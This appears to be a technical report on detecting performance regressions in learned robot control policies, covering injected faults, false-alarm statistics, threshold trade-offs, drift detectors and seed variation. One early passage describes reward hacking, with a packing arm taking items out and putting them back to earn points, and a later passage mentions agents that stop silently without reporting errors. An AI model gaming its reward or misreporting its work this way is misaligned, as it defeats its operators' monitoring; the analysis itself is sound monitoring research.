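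Real faults would be better test material, but they are hard to collect. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports successfully reproducing 49 of the 90 bugs it tested from published collections, all of which other researchers should be able to reproduce.

Bad training would probably be detected at a different rate than injected noise. Qin and colleagues damaged all four networks at once, but a bad retraining might spoil only one, which controls the arms for about a quarter of each episode. The loss of reward could then be much smaller and stay below the threshold, although an early mistake can also ruin the rest of the episode.

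Training faults can also raise the score. In *reward hacking*, a policy learns to collect points without doing the task properly. For example, a packing arm that earns points for every item it places might learn to take items out and put them back. A dip detector that monitors reward would record this as an improvement. *Governed Capability Evolution* tests its checks on hand-designed faults and acknowledges that real training faults such as reward hacking would be a stronger test.

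More severe damage is not always easier to detect. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on sensor data from industrial processes. One detector flags unusually fast changes in the readings, but some of the planted disturbances shifted readings by a constant amount, which leaves the difference between consecutive readings unchanged. On data from a real facility, this detector did no better than guessing on the constant shifts at any of four severity levels, even though it detected four other disturbances perfectly. A detector's score on one type of damage can therefore be a poor guide to its score on another.

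### Are the severities realistic?

Qin and colleagues chose the noise level so that the damage would exceed the gate's limit. This is a sensible way to test the mechanism, but it does not show how severe regressions are in practice.

Natural regressions may be milder than injected ones, judging by their own runs. The gate rejected nine clean candidates for falling more than 10% short, and the calculation above suggests that most of them were worse. The rollback runs used the same learning method and deployed every candidate, so they probably contained some natural regressions too. Yet the detector never fired without an injection. One explanation is that the natural losses were mostly between 10% and 15%, too small for the detector. If so, it missed some regressions in the runs where it raised no false alarms. The evidence is indirect, because the two sets of runs were separate and nobody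 checked how good the clean candidates were.

The choice of test cases determined the result even more directly in *Governed Capability Evolution*. The paper built 24 faulty versions of a robot's skills and ran pre-release checks on them.

| Type of fault | Stopped before release |
|---|---|
| Incompatible inputs or outputs | 6 of 6 |
| Excessive permissions | 6 of 6 |
| Clearly worse behaviour | 6 of 6 |
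| Marginal faults, close to the acceptance limit | 0 of 6 |

The overall detection rate was again 75%, but here it simply reflects the decision to make a quarter of the faults marginal. With twelve marginal faults and twelve clear ones, the same checks would have caught 50%.

The packing arm's operators could estimate a more realistic rate from past regressions. If they keep every version that turned out worse, they can measure how far each one's performance dropped, look up the chance of an alarm for each drop in the table, and average those chances. Suppose ten past regressions were drops of 5%, six were 10%, three were 20% and one was 25%. A single check would catch about 4.5 of the 20, or 22%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the list omits any regression that nobody noticed.

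### Do real regressions arrive as suddenly?

Each injected regression appeared in full between one iteration and the next and affected every episode. That is the easiest case for this detector, which is much worse at catching slow declines and intermittent faults.

Retraining produces sudden changes because each new version replaces the old one all at once. The sudden onset of the injected regressions is therefore realistic for a single bad version, but less realistic for a series of slightly bad versions or for changes in the robot and its surroundings.

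*Governed Capability Evolution* installed new versions of a simulated robot's skills, then introduced sensor noise, delayed the motors, changed where objects appeared, or did all three. It reports that 79.6% of rollback attempts succeeded, with 48 attempts in each of five runs.

That number is the share of triggered rollbacks that returned the robot to a safe, working state. It excludes cases where conditions changed and the monitor did not react, so it is not a detection rate, although it is close to the 75% detection rate from Qin and colleagues.

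An operator needs both figures. If a detector catches 75% of regressions and rollback then succeeds 80% of the time, the system rescues only 60% of them. (The two rates come from different robots and different kinds of damage, so 60% is an illustration, not an estimate for either system.)

About one rollback in five failed, which is not surprising when the change is in the robot or its surroundings rather than the new version. The success rate ranged from 78% to 82% across all types of change, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

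Preparation seems to matter more. Before release, the full system checks whether rollback would still work with the new version, for example whether the old version can still be loaded. The paper estimates from recorded results, not new runs, that the success rate would fall to 58.3% without this check. All of these rollbacks took place in a simulator that can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm holding a box would first have to put it down or reach a safe position.

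### From a simulator to a real plant

Qin and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. The simulator added sensor noise of about one centimetre and made motor commands fail 5% of the time, but a real robot also has worn joints, loose cables and people nearby. No one has tested this dip detector on a physical robot.

Blakely provides the closest available comparison, although it concerns industrial plants. It tested 11 detectors on data from a widely used simulation of a chemical plant and from a real test facility that uses sodium to carry heat. To imitate cyberattacks, it altered recordings of normal operation from both by the same method. The size of each alteration depended on the sensor's normal range. Every detector could raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal samples, which is about three a day at one sample every 30 seconds.

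The table below shows the share of altered samples that the best detector of each type flagged, at the second-lowest of four severity levels. The detectors are either classical, meaning they use established statistical methods, or neural.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
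| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the real plant, the neural detectors lost almost all of their ability to detect sensor drift, while the best classical detector still caught it every time. But the classical detectors failed on the oscillation in flow. Reducing every simulated rate by the same proportion would therefore not predict the real plant's results.

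A rate of 10% in this table means that the detector flagged a tenth of the altered samples, not that it missed nine disturbances in ten. An hour contains 120 samples, so at that rate the detector would raise about twelve alarms during an hour-long disturbance, and the operators would probably notice. These rates cannot be compared directly with Qin and colleagues' nine of twelve, which counts whole regressions.

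The comparison also has a basic weakness, which Blakely acknowledges. The simulated process is a chemical plant and the real one is a sodium loop, so the difference in detection may come from the type of plant rather than the simulation. The disturbances were artificial in both cases, so the experiment does not show how well planted faults represent natural ones. Blakely cites a benchmark of thirty methods by Hartung and colleagues that used each process's own faults. Average scores on data from two real pilot plants were far below those usually published for the same chemical simulator, which makes it less likely that Blakely's result is peculiar to one facility.

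The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator to the real plant better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% limit, only about 22% of detector pairs switched order. With so few detectors, this could be partly chance, and Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one.

A simulator may therefore help the packing arm's engineers choose between two detectors, but they would have to measure the detection rate on the arm itself. They could run a deliberately weakened policy for thirty episodes, packing boxes with unbreakable test items, and repeat this at several severities, starting with the smallest performance loss they would want to detect.

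## False alarms and their trade against missed drops

Qin and colleagues' detector missed three regressions, which appeared as dips of 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% would have caught one of them, and lowering it to 5% would have caught all three. But a healthy policy's score sometimes falls by 5% as well, so a 5% threshold would also have caused needless rollbacks.

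### Three rates under one name

"False-alarm rate" can mean any of these:

- the chance that one check of a healthy system raises an alarm
- the chance of at least one false alarm over a whole deployment
- the share of all alarms that are false

If each check has a false-alarm chance of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, the chance over 100 checks is 63%. To keep it to 5%, p has to be about 0.05%.

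Checks of the same deployment are rarely fully independent. A fixed baseline that is too high adds the same error to every check, so one healthy deployment may have many false alarms and another none.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the system gets worse. If it never does, every alarm is false, even if the detector raises false alarms on only 0.05% of checks. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) uses "false alarm rate" for this share, so its figures are not comparable with a rate per check.

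Iovine and colleagues also count the first alarm within a set window after a change as a true detection, further alarms in that window as repeats, and any alarm outside a window as false. The window's length can change the result. In the earlier CUSUM example, the packing arm got worse in week 4 and the alarm came at the sixth measurement. That alarm is a true detection if the window is six measurements long, but if the window is five, it is a false alarm and the regression counts as missed.

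Another choice is which systems count as healthy. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested monitors on programs that AI agents had written, such as one that adds and removes servers for a simulated online service. One monitor learned the normal ranges of many recorded variables. In three of the five task domains, it raised an alarm in at most 3% of episodes when nothing had changed. When the environment had changed but the program still worked, it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases. A false-alarm rate measured only on unchanged data would have hidden this. (Some of those alarms may have been useful, because Cao and colleagues count a program as working if it keeps half of its original score.)

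### What "no false alarms" proves

Qin and colleagues report that their detector never fired without an injection. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Checks without a false alarm | Upper limit on the rate per check |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
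| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of checks.

The study has twelve repeat tests of undamaged policies and forty iterations without an injection in the rollback runs. Forty checks without a false alarm are consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 7%, and a detector run weekly at that rate would raise nearly four false alarms a year. If the detector needs three earlier scores before it can fire, only 28 of the forty iterations count, and the upper limit rises to 10%.

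All forty iterations come from four runs, none of which had a false alarm. If each run counts as one observation, this result is consistent with up to a 53% chance of at least one false alarm per run. The true rate may well be far lower, but forty checks are too few to show it.

### The trade at a single check

A simple model shows how each threshold affects false alarms and missed drops. In this model, the measured dip equals the true loss plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

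The 4 points are roughly what Qin and colleagues measured. At the strongest noise level in their severity tests, two of the four runs lost about 18% on average. The dips across the three damaged copies in each of these runs had standard deviations of 3.3 and 4.8 points. The 4 is only a round figure, because three copies are very few and the spread includes real differences between the injections as well as chance in the episodes. It is close to the 4.4 points calculated earlier for the packing arm.

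With a threshold of 15%, a healthy policy sets off an alarm only if noise raises its measured drop by 3.75 standard deviations. A policy whose performance has dropped 18% is missed if noise lowers the measured drop by 0.75 standard deviations or more. The last column of the table assumes that one check in fifty follows an 18% drop and that the policy is healthy at the other 49.

| Threshold | 18% drops detected | False alarms per healthy check | At least one in 100 healthy checks | Share of alarms that are false |
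|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 77% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 12% | 93% | 0.13% | 13% | 7% |
| 10% | 98% | 0.6% | 46% | 24% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 11% | over 99.9% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold from 15% to 12% removes more than two thirds of the misses and keeps false alarms rare. A 5% threshold detects only 2% more of these drops than a 10% threshold but raises 17 times as many false alarms. It would have raised about four false alarms on Qin and colleagues' forty clean iterations.

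The false-alarm column is much less certain than the detection column. If the noise is 5 points instead of 4, the 15% threshold still detects 73% of the drops, but false alarms become 15 times as common. If extreme values are somewhat more common than in a normal distribution (Student's t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same spread), the false-alarm rate at that threshold rises from 0.01% to about 0.24%, or from one false alarm in two centuries of weekly checks to one in eight years.

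The model also assumes that healthy dips average zero. In the experiment they didn't, because the baselines were too low. In the worst affected run, even a 5% threshold would almost never have raised a false alarm, and it would have detected drops much less often than the table suggests.

A lower threshold also catches smaller losses. A policy that is 8% worse sets off an alarm 4% of the time at a 15% threshold and 31% of the time at a 10% threshold. These alarms are false if the operators tolerate an 8% loss.

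### More episodes per check

For a given amount of noise, changing the threshold only trades false alarms against missed drops. Reducing the noise lowers both. If every score, including those in the baseline, is averaged over more episodes, the noise falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. The table below keeps the threshold at 12%.

| Episodes per check | Noise | 18% drops detected | False alarms per healthy check |
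|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.7 points | 86% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 4.0 points | 93% | 0.13% |
| 60 | 2.8 points | 98% | 0.001% |
| 120 | 2.0 points | 99.9% | practically none |

These gains are somewhat optimistic, because running more episodes does not reduce differences between injections or an error that a whole batch shares.

Operators can also work backwards from the errors they accept. Suppose they want a 90% chance of detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per check. The drop then has to be at least 4.57 times the noise (3.29 standard deviations to keep false alarms that rare, plus 1.28 to detect nine drops in ten). The number of episodes per check is

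n = 30 × (4 × 4.57 / drop)²

with the drop in percentage points. An 18% drop takes 31 episodes, a 10% drop takes 100 and a 5% drop takes about 400. Qin and colleagues' thirty episodes were therefore nearly enough for an 18% drop, but with a threshold of about 13%, not 15%.

Extra episodes are most useful when the first result looks bad. Mozilla already takes this approach to testing its browser's speed. According to Besbes and colleagues, when a statistical test suggests a slowdown, Mozilla's system reruns the speed tests several times on the suspected software changes and repeats the statistical test before creating an alert.

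The packing arm could do the same with a threshold of 10%. If the first thirty episodes show a larger dip, the arm runs thirty more with the same policy and rolls back only if those also fall more than 10% short. An 18% drop would trigger a rollback 95.5% of the time (0.977²), and a healthy policy would trigger one about 0.004% of the time (0.0062²). This catches more drops and raises fewer false alarms than a single check at 15%, and a healthy arm would need the extra episodes in fewer than one week in a hundred. These figures assume that the two results are independent. If the baseline is too high or a camera has slipped, the same error affects both batches.

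### Lorden's limit on delay

Detectors that add up evidence over many checks face a similar trade, between false alarms and delay. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved how good such a detector can be. Let γ be the average run length of a healthy system. For large γ, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

ln γ / I

where I is the average evidence that one check provides after the change. "Worst-case" means that the change comes at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful scores.

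CUSUM measures evidence of a drop by adding up log-probability ratios. A healthy system occasionally produces strong evidence by chance, and each extra unit of evidence makes this about 2.7 times rarer. To limit false alarms to one in γ checks, a detector must collect about ln γ units before raising an alarm. With normal noise, a drop of δ standard deviations adds an average of I = δ²/2 units per check, so detecting it takes about (ln γ)/I checks.

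For a run length of 1,000 checks and noise of 4 points, the formula gives these delays:

| True loss | Evidence per check | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 10.1 | less than one check |
| 4% | 0.5 | 14 checks |
| 2% | 0.125 | 55 checks |

Halving the size of a performance drop quadruples the detection delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 4.6 checks to the delay for a 4% drop and 18 checks for a 2% drop, but almost nothing for an 18% drop.

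The formula leaves out a constant that makes a noticeable difference at ordinary run lengths. The one-sided version of the CUSUM chart described earlier has a healthy run length of about 930 checks and detects a one-standard-deviation drop after 10.4 checks, whereas the formula gives 13.7. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing settings than for predicting a particular delay.

Lorden also proved that CUSUM reaches this limit as run lengths grow, if its designers know the size of the drop. Engineers who want a much shorter delay without more false alarms therefore need less noisy scores rather than a better rule for adding them up.

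### Input-drift detectors over thirty days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted the false alarms of five input-drift detectors over thirty simulated days of monitoring. The test used the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 records and 14 variables. Each day, the detectors compared a random batch with a fixed reference set drawn from the same data, so every alarm was false.

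In a separate test, Singh gradually raised the ages in the incoming data over ten days. The right-hand columns below give the share of days on which each detector detected the shift, for a total shift of 5 or 20 years. All figures are averages over five seeds.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Days detected, 5-year shift | Days detected, 20-year shift |
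|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

PSI, the population stability index, sorts a variable's values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the reference share of bin i and aᵢ is its share in the new batch. The usual threshold is 0.2, whatever the size of the batch. But small batches fill the bins unevenly by chance. With ten bins and a large reference set, an unchanged variable has an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size. For a batch of 50 that is 0.18, just under the threshold, so at least one of 14 variables will almost certainly exceed it. From 300 records a day, PSI raised no false alarms at all.

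A dip detector with a fixed percentage threshold has the same weakness. If operators cut each check of the packing arm from thirty episodes to five and kept the 15% threshold, the noise would grow from 4 to 9.8 points. The false-alarm rate would rise from 0.01% to about 6% per check, and thirty checks of a healthy arm would have an 86% chance of at least one false alarm.

A low false-alarm count is not enough to show that a detector works. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole records instead of one variable at a time, raised hardly any false alarms but detected none of the age shifts. Singh attributes this to the default settings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did best overall and detected a 20-year shift after two days on average.

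Singh also tried the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. If 14 independent variables each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise a false alarm on 51% of days. Testing each variable at 0.05/14, or 0.36%, brings the daily chance back to about 5%. The correction does not cover repetition over time, and a 5% chance per day still gives a 79% chance of a false alarm within thirty days. (The BFAR procedure and the time-uniform bounds described earlier do account for repeated checks.)

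Singh claims that the correction substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced detection. The detailed results do not support this, because they list the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction for every detector and batch size, and give no detection rates for the corrected tests. The counts are also surprisingly low. A single test with a 5% error rate should raise about 1.5 false alarms in thirty days, but KS averaged 0.4 or fewer. The software may have applied the same strict threshold in both cases. The correction itself is sound, but this experiment provides no evidence of how much it reduces detection.

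### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors that monitor a model's error rate, and so are more like the dip detector. They used 16 data streams and nine configurations of a simple prediction model, and no detector was best on every measure. Page–Hinkley and DDM were among the best at avoiding false alarms, but they reacted slowly even to the changes they detected. (DDM raises an alarm when the error rate has risen far enough above its lowest level so far.) ADWIN, which compares older and newer results within a window of adjustable length, detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but it raised more false alarms.

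This pattern agrees with Lorden's limit. Every detector ran with its default settings, so the comparison partly measures how cautiously the designers chose them. It does not show that some detectors are inherently slow, because an engineer could make ADWIN stricter or DDM more sensitive.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much the monitored model matters. Iovine and colleagues ran three of the detectors on one simulated stream with gradual changes, varying only the model whose errors the detectors tracked. The two models below are naive Bayes, a simple probability model, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive.

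| Monitored model | Detector | Predictions between false alarms | Average delay, in predictions | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

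With naive Bayes, the detector with the fewest false alarms also missed the most changes. With the Hoeffding tree, DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often as it did with naive Bayes, and more often than the other two detectors, even though its settings and the data stream were the same. An operator therefore can't expect a published false-alarm rate to hold for a different model.

The delays cover only detected changes, so a detector that misses all the difficult cases can look fast. The delay needs to be read together with the share of changes missed.

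### Mozilla's alerts

Mozilla's records provide field data from ordinary software. The 12.5% share of invalid alerts mentioned earlier comes from Besbes and colleagues' analysis of 3,912 groups of alerts about browser speed. Engineers had marked 2,203 groups as valid and 488 as invalid. The other 1,221 were still unresolved, and the 12.5% figure includes none of them as false alarms.

Among the groups that engineers had settled, the share was 18%. If every unresolved group turned out to be false, it would be 44%.

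To find out what the system missed, eleven Mozilla engineers marked the changes in 174 series of measurements by hand. Compared with their marks, Mozilla's rule had a precision of 99.2%, so fewer than 1% of its alarms were false, and a recall (detection rate) of 57.7%. The precision is far higher than in the field, probably in part because the 174 series came from Mozilla's two most reliable groups of tests. The scoring was also generous, since an alarm counted as correct if even one engineer had marked a change within five revisions of it.

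The rule's recall is probably inflated too, because the scoring method adds a trivial change at the start of every series. A program that never raises an alarm would still score 26.8%.

Besbes and colleagues then combined six statistical tests, including Mozilla's own, and varied how many had to agree before an alarm.

| Tests that must agree | Marked changes detected | Share of alarms that are false |
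|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 51% |
| 2 | 80% | 28% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 4 | 65% | 5% |
| 5 | 55% | 2% |
| 6 | 43% | 0.1% |

Raising the requirement from one vote to two removes a large share of the false alarms and lowers detection by 7 points. Raising it from five to six lowers detection by 12 points and removes almost no false alarms, because few are left. The normal model showed the same pattern at its strictest settings.

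In a survey of twelve Mozilla practitioners, eleven agreed that reducing missed alerts should take priority because misses affect users. They were evenly split on whether reducing false alerts should. They had already seen in the survey materials that the current rule misses about 42% of changes and raises few false alerts, which Besbes and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the answers. One false alert took an engineer about four working days to investigate.

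### When regressions are rare

A detector can do very well in a test and still raise mostly false alarms in service, because failures are usually far more common in tests than in ordinary operation. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) give an example in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their detector looks for silent failures, in which an AI agent stops before finishing a task but reports no error. It flagged 63% of failed runs at a threshold that allowed it to flag 10% of successful ones.

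In the test data, 87% of the runs were failures, so 98% of the alarms were correct. In a deployment where 5% of runs fail, 1,000 runs would contain 50 failures and 950 successes. The detector would flag about 32 of the failures and 95 of the successes, so only 25% of its alarms would be correct. The general formula is

share of correct alarms = d × π / [d × π + f × (1 − π)]

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate per healthy case and π is the share of cases that are failures. If only 1% of runs fail, the share of correct alarms drops to 6%. A stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, raises the two figures to 38% and 10% and lowers the detection rate to 58%.

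The true shares could differ quite a bit from the measured ones, because the test included only 21 successful runs. A false-alarm rate of 10% corresponds to about two of those runs.

The packing arm has the same problem. At a 10% threshold, about 24% of its alarms are false if one check in fifty follows an 18% drop. If such drops are ten times rarer, 76% are false with the same detector. A good promotion gate can make these drops rarer, so operators who improve the gate should expect a larger share of the remaining alarms to be false, and may want to raise the detector's threshold.

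### What an alarm and a miss cost

In the normal model, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

drop/2 + (noise²/drop) × ln[(1 − π) × F / (π × M)]

where F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a miss and π is the share of checks that follow a drop. For an 18% drop, noise of 4 points and one drop in fifty checks, the best threshold is 12.5% when both errors cost the same. A threshold of 15% is best only if a false alarm costs about 17 times as much as a miss.

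That would be unusual for rollback. Suppose each week's retraining improves the packing arm by 1%, and any bad version stays in service for a week. A needless rollback then loses 1% of a week's output, while a missed drop loses 18%. The best threshold is about 10%. If the alarm instead stops the arm for a day of inspection, a false alarm loses a seventh of the week's output, and the best threshold is about 12%.

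Operators don't need precise costs for this calculation. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in either cost moves the threshold by only about 2 points. The formula assumes that all drops are the same size, but real regressions vary. Operators may also set a threshold according to how much loss they are willing to accept.

Cao and colleagues measured losses of this kind with their agent-written programs. They replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. An alarm called the agent back for a repair session, but only one session was allowed per deployment. For the program that adjusts the number of servers, they counted all 48 deployments with a change, including those in which the program kept working. The table gives the work done over the ten days as a share of what the program would have done without the change.

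| | No alarms | The program's own checks | Monitor of normal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments with a repair session | 0% | 42% | 83% |
| Value if sessions are free | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Value if a session costs one day's work | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The monitor called for twice as many sessions, many of them unnecessary, but still gave a better net result, because an unnoticed failure reduces output every day until the deployment ends. It kept this advantage until a session used up 3.7 days of work. On deployments where the program had kept working, the monitor's calls produced a net loss, which was 0.04 when a session used up one day.

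A simpler rule was about as valuable as the monitor in deployments where the program failed, with a value of 0.82 against 0.83. It raised an alarm when a day's task success fell by half, so it was a dip detector with a very high threshold. Across three domains, it fired on at most 11% of the programs that still worked. Its success depended on the failures being large, since Cao and colleagues count only a loss of more than half as a failure.

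False alarms can also use up a limited capacity to respond. In Seaquest, an arcade game, replacing the program's own checks with the monitor raised the value of failing deployments by 0.35. The gain was 0.21 when Cao and colleagues assumed that calls before the change did not use up the single repair session. The remaining 0.14 came from deployments in which the program's own checks had used that session before anything went wrong. A robot team that can investigate only one alarm a week has the same problem.

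The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Sadeghian and colleagues compare retraining, alerting a person and rollback. They score each policy by its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for every response. By default, the penalty for an alert is a twentieth of the penalty for retraining, and the penalty for a rollback is a fifth of it.

One scheme retrains only when several conditions hold. Before any real change occurred, it retrained only an eighth to a third as often as a policy that retrains at every alarm. But its final score was lower than that policy's on most of the streams where the dates of the changes were known. In avoiding needless retraining, it also missed or delayed some useful retraining.

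The best policy depended on how heavily the score penalized retraining relative to wrong predictions. When the penalty was low, frequent retraining did best. At higher penalties, the cautious scheme beat three simple policies (retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and never responding) on four of 13 streams, each within a limited range of penalties. When one retraining counted the same as one wrong prediction, removing the trial period for new models, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. At that penalty, a needless retraining does almost no harm, and the trial period mainly delays the use of better models. The appropriate penalty would be very different for a packing arm that crushes parcels while it tries out a new control policy.

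## Why detection depends on the run's random seed

In Qin and colleagues' four rollback runs, labelled by seed, the detector caught all three injected regressions with seeds 7, 42 and 123, and none with seed 2024. The average detection rate was 75%, but an operator usually deploys the result of a single run, and so would have had a detector that caught either all three regressions or none.

Three misses can fall among twelve injections in 220 ways, and all three land in the same run in only four of them. Misses scattered at random would therefore produce this pattern 1.8% of the time. That figure slightly overstates how surprising the pattern is, because nobody predicted it in advance, but the pattern is still a good reason to look for a shared cause.

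### Twelve injections, about four observations

Results from the same run tend to resemble each other because they share a training history. Statisticians call this *clustering*. If the packing arm's engineers damage one trained policy three times, they learn mostly about that policy. They would learn more about packing arms in general from the same number of tests by damaging three separately trained policies once each.

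The *design effect* measures how much information clustering costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of results per run and ρ is the correlation between results in the same run. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would carry the same information. In the rollback runs m is 3, and the results within each run always agreed, so ρ is 1. The design effect is then 3, and twelve injections carry the information of four.

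Treating all twelve as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 95% for the detection rate. Counting by run gives a much less precise estimate. A run is *blind* if the detector catches nothing in it. One blind run in four is consistent with a true share of blind runs anywhere from 0.6% to 81%, so the detector might fail in very few deployments or in most of them.

Narrowing that range takes many runs. If 5% of all runs were blind, the chance of seeing none in n runs would be 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in twenty is blind would therefore take 59 runs with no blind ones, nearly fifteen times as many as the study had.

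A large number of episodes can make a rate look more precise than it is when the episodes come from only a few runs. In the same study, Qin and colleagues measured how often a single policy that had put the peg in the hole still held it there at the end of the episode. The rates in the four runs were 81%, 82%, 79% and 52%. Treating the 660 episodes as independent gives an interval of about 70% to 76% for the overall rate. Qin and colleagues resampled whole runs instead and got 59% to 82%, which is more than three times as wide.

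The sizes of the injected dips, however, show no clustering within runs. The twelve dips in the rollback runs had a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points. If they were independent, averages of three should have a standard deviation of 7.2/√3, or 4.2 points, and the four run averages had one of 4.1. With only four runs, though, this result is also compatible with a within-run correlation of up to about 0.8. The twelve injections are therefore equivalent to between four and twelve independent ones, and four is the safe number to use for planning.

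### Damage close to the threshold

Qin and colleagues attribute the blind run to how much the noise hurt the policy's performance. In the severity tests they ran after training, the same amount of noise hurt some policies much more than others.

| Seed | Average drop at noise level 0.5 | Alarms at 0.35 | Alarms at 0.5 | Caught during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22.7% to 27.5% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
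| 42 | 17.7% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 123 | 22.7% to 27.5% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2024 | 18.3% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

(The paper gives one range for seeds 7 and 123 together.)

With seeds 42 and 2024, the average drop was only about 3 points above the 15% threshold, so ordinary variation could bring a regression's drop below the threshold and hide it. If this explanation is right, the detector could have missed regressions in either run, and it did so with seed 2024 by chance.

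This explains why that run was at risk of missing dips, but not why it missed all of them. The drops in its three damaged copies had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If dips during training varied around 18.3% by the same amount, each would have a 25% chance of falling below the threshold, and three independent misses would happen about 1.5% of the time. The missed dips were also well below the threshold, averaging 9.6%, about half the drop in the severity test.

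So something shared within the run probably also contributed, although the evidence is weak. Each average is based on three readings, and a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

One possible explanation is an unusually low baseline. The detector's median baseline lags about two iterations behind an improving policy. If the policy with seed 2024 was improving by about 5% per iteration, its baseline would have been about 10% below the undamaged policy's score, and a true loss of 18.3% would have looked like a dip of 9.6%. A baseline error of that size did occur in one of the four runs at the end of training, but the published range does not show which. A mean baseline would not have solved the problem. It raises the third dip to 19.2%, but the other two would still have averaged about 9%.

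The finished policies in the severity tests may also have differed from those in service when the damage was injected at iterations 5, 8 and 11. Damage takes little reward from a policy that has learned little, because most of its reward comes from easy parts of the task that it can still do. The three missed dips of 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, followed by 18.3% at the end, are consistent with damage taking more reward as the policy learned, but four noisy numbers are consistent with many other explanations too.

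The study's released result files include each run's scores, so anyone could check whether the seed-2024 policy was improving unusually fast or scoring unusually low before each injection.

### What the seed controlled

The released code did not pass the seed to the simulator, so another run with seed 2024 would have different sensor noise, motor failures and object positions. The results therefore don't show that 2024 is an unlucky seed.

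This description of the code is partly an inference, because the released function crashes with the software versions that Qin and colleagues used. The program that produced the results must therefore have differed in at least one line. Their corrected version gives each parallel simulator its own seed for sensor noise and motor failures, but it does not control where objects start, so a run still cannot be repeated exactly.

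The seed number determines little about a run. With seed 123, the average injected dip was 7.7% when every candidate entered service, the smallest of the four seeds, but 21.9% in the rollback experiment, the largest. The two rules act identically until the detector first raises an alarm, so the two runs would have been identical up to that point if the seed had fixed every random choice. If the detector had been used on the run with the small dips, the blind run might have occurred with seed 123.

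The contrast is even larger for seed 7. In the study's comparison of training methods, the rotating policies succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts (73.3%) at their best check with this seed. In a rerun with the same method and seed but more detailed measurements, they succeeded in only 9 of 600 attempts (1.5%) across all twenty iterations.

Whether a detector misses regressions therefore depends on the particular run, not on the seed number. Operators would gain nothing by avoiding seed 2024, since the detector might catch every regression in a new run with that seed. A detector's success with seed 7 last year doesn't show that it will work in this year's run with the same seed.

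To find out which random choices matter, engineers would have to vary them separately. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies sources of randomness in training individually, instead of changing one global seed that affects them all. For the dip detector, an engineer could fix the simulator's random choices and change only the networks' starting values, then do the reverse, and see which change moves the dips more.

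### An old problem in reinforcement learning

Variation between runs has been a problem for years in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known code collections included a search for the best random seed. A researcher who uses such a search can report a lucky run as if it were typical.

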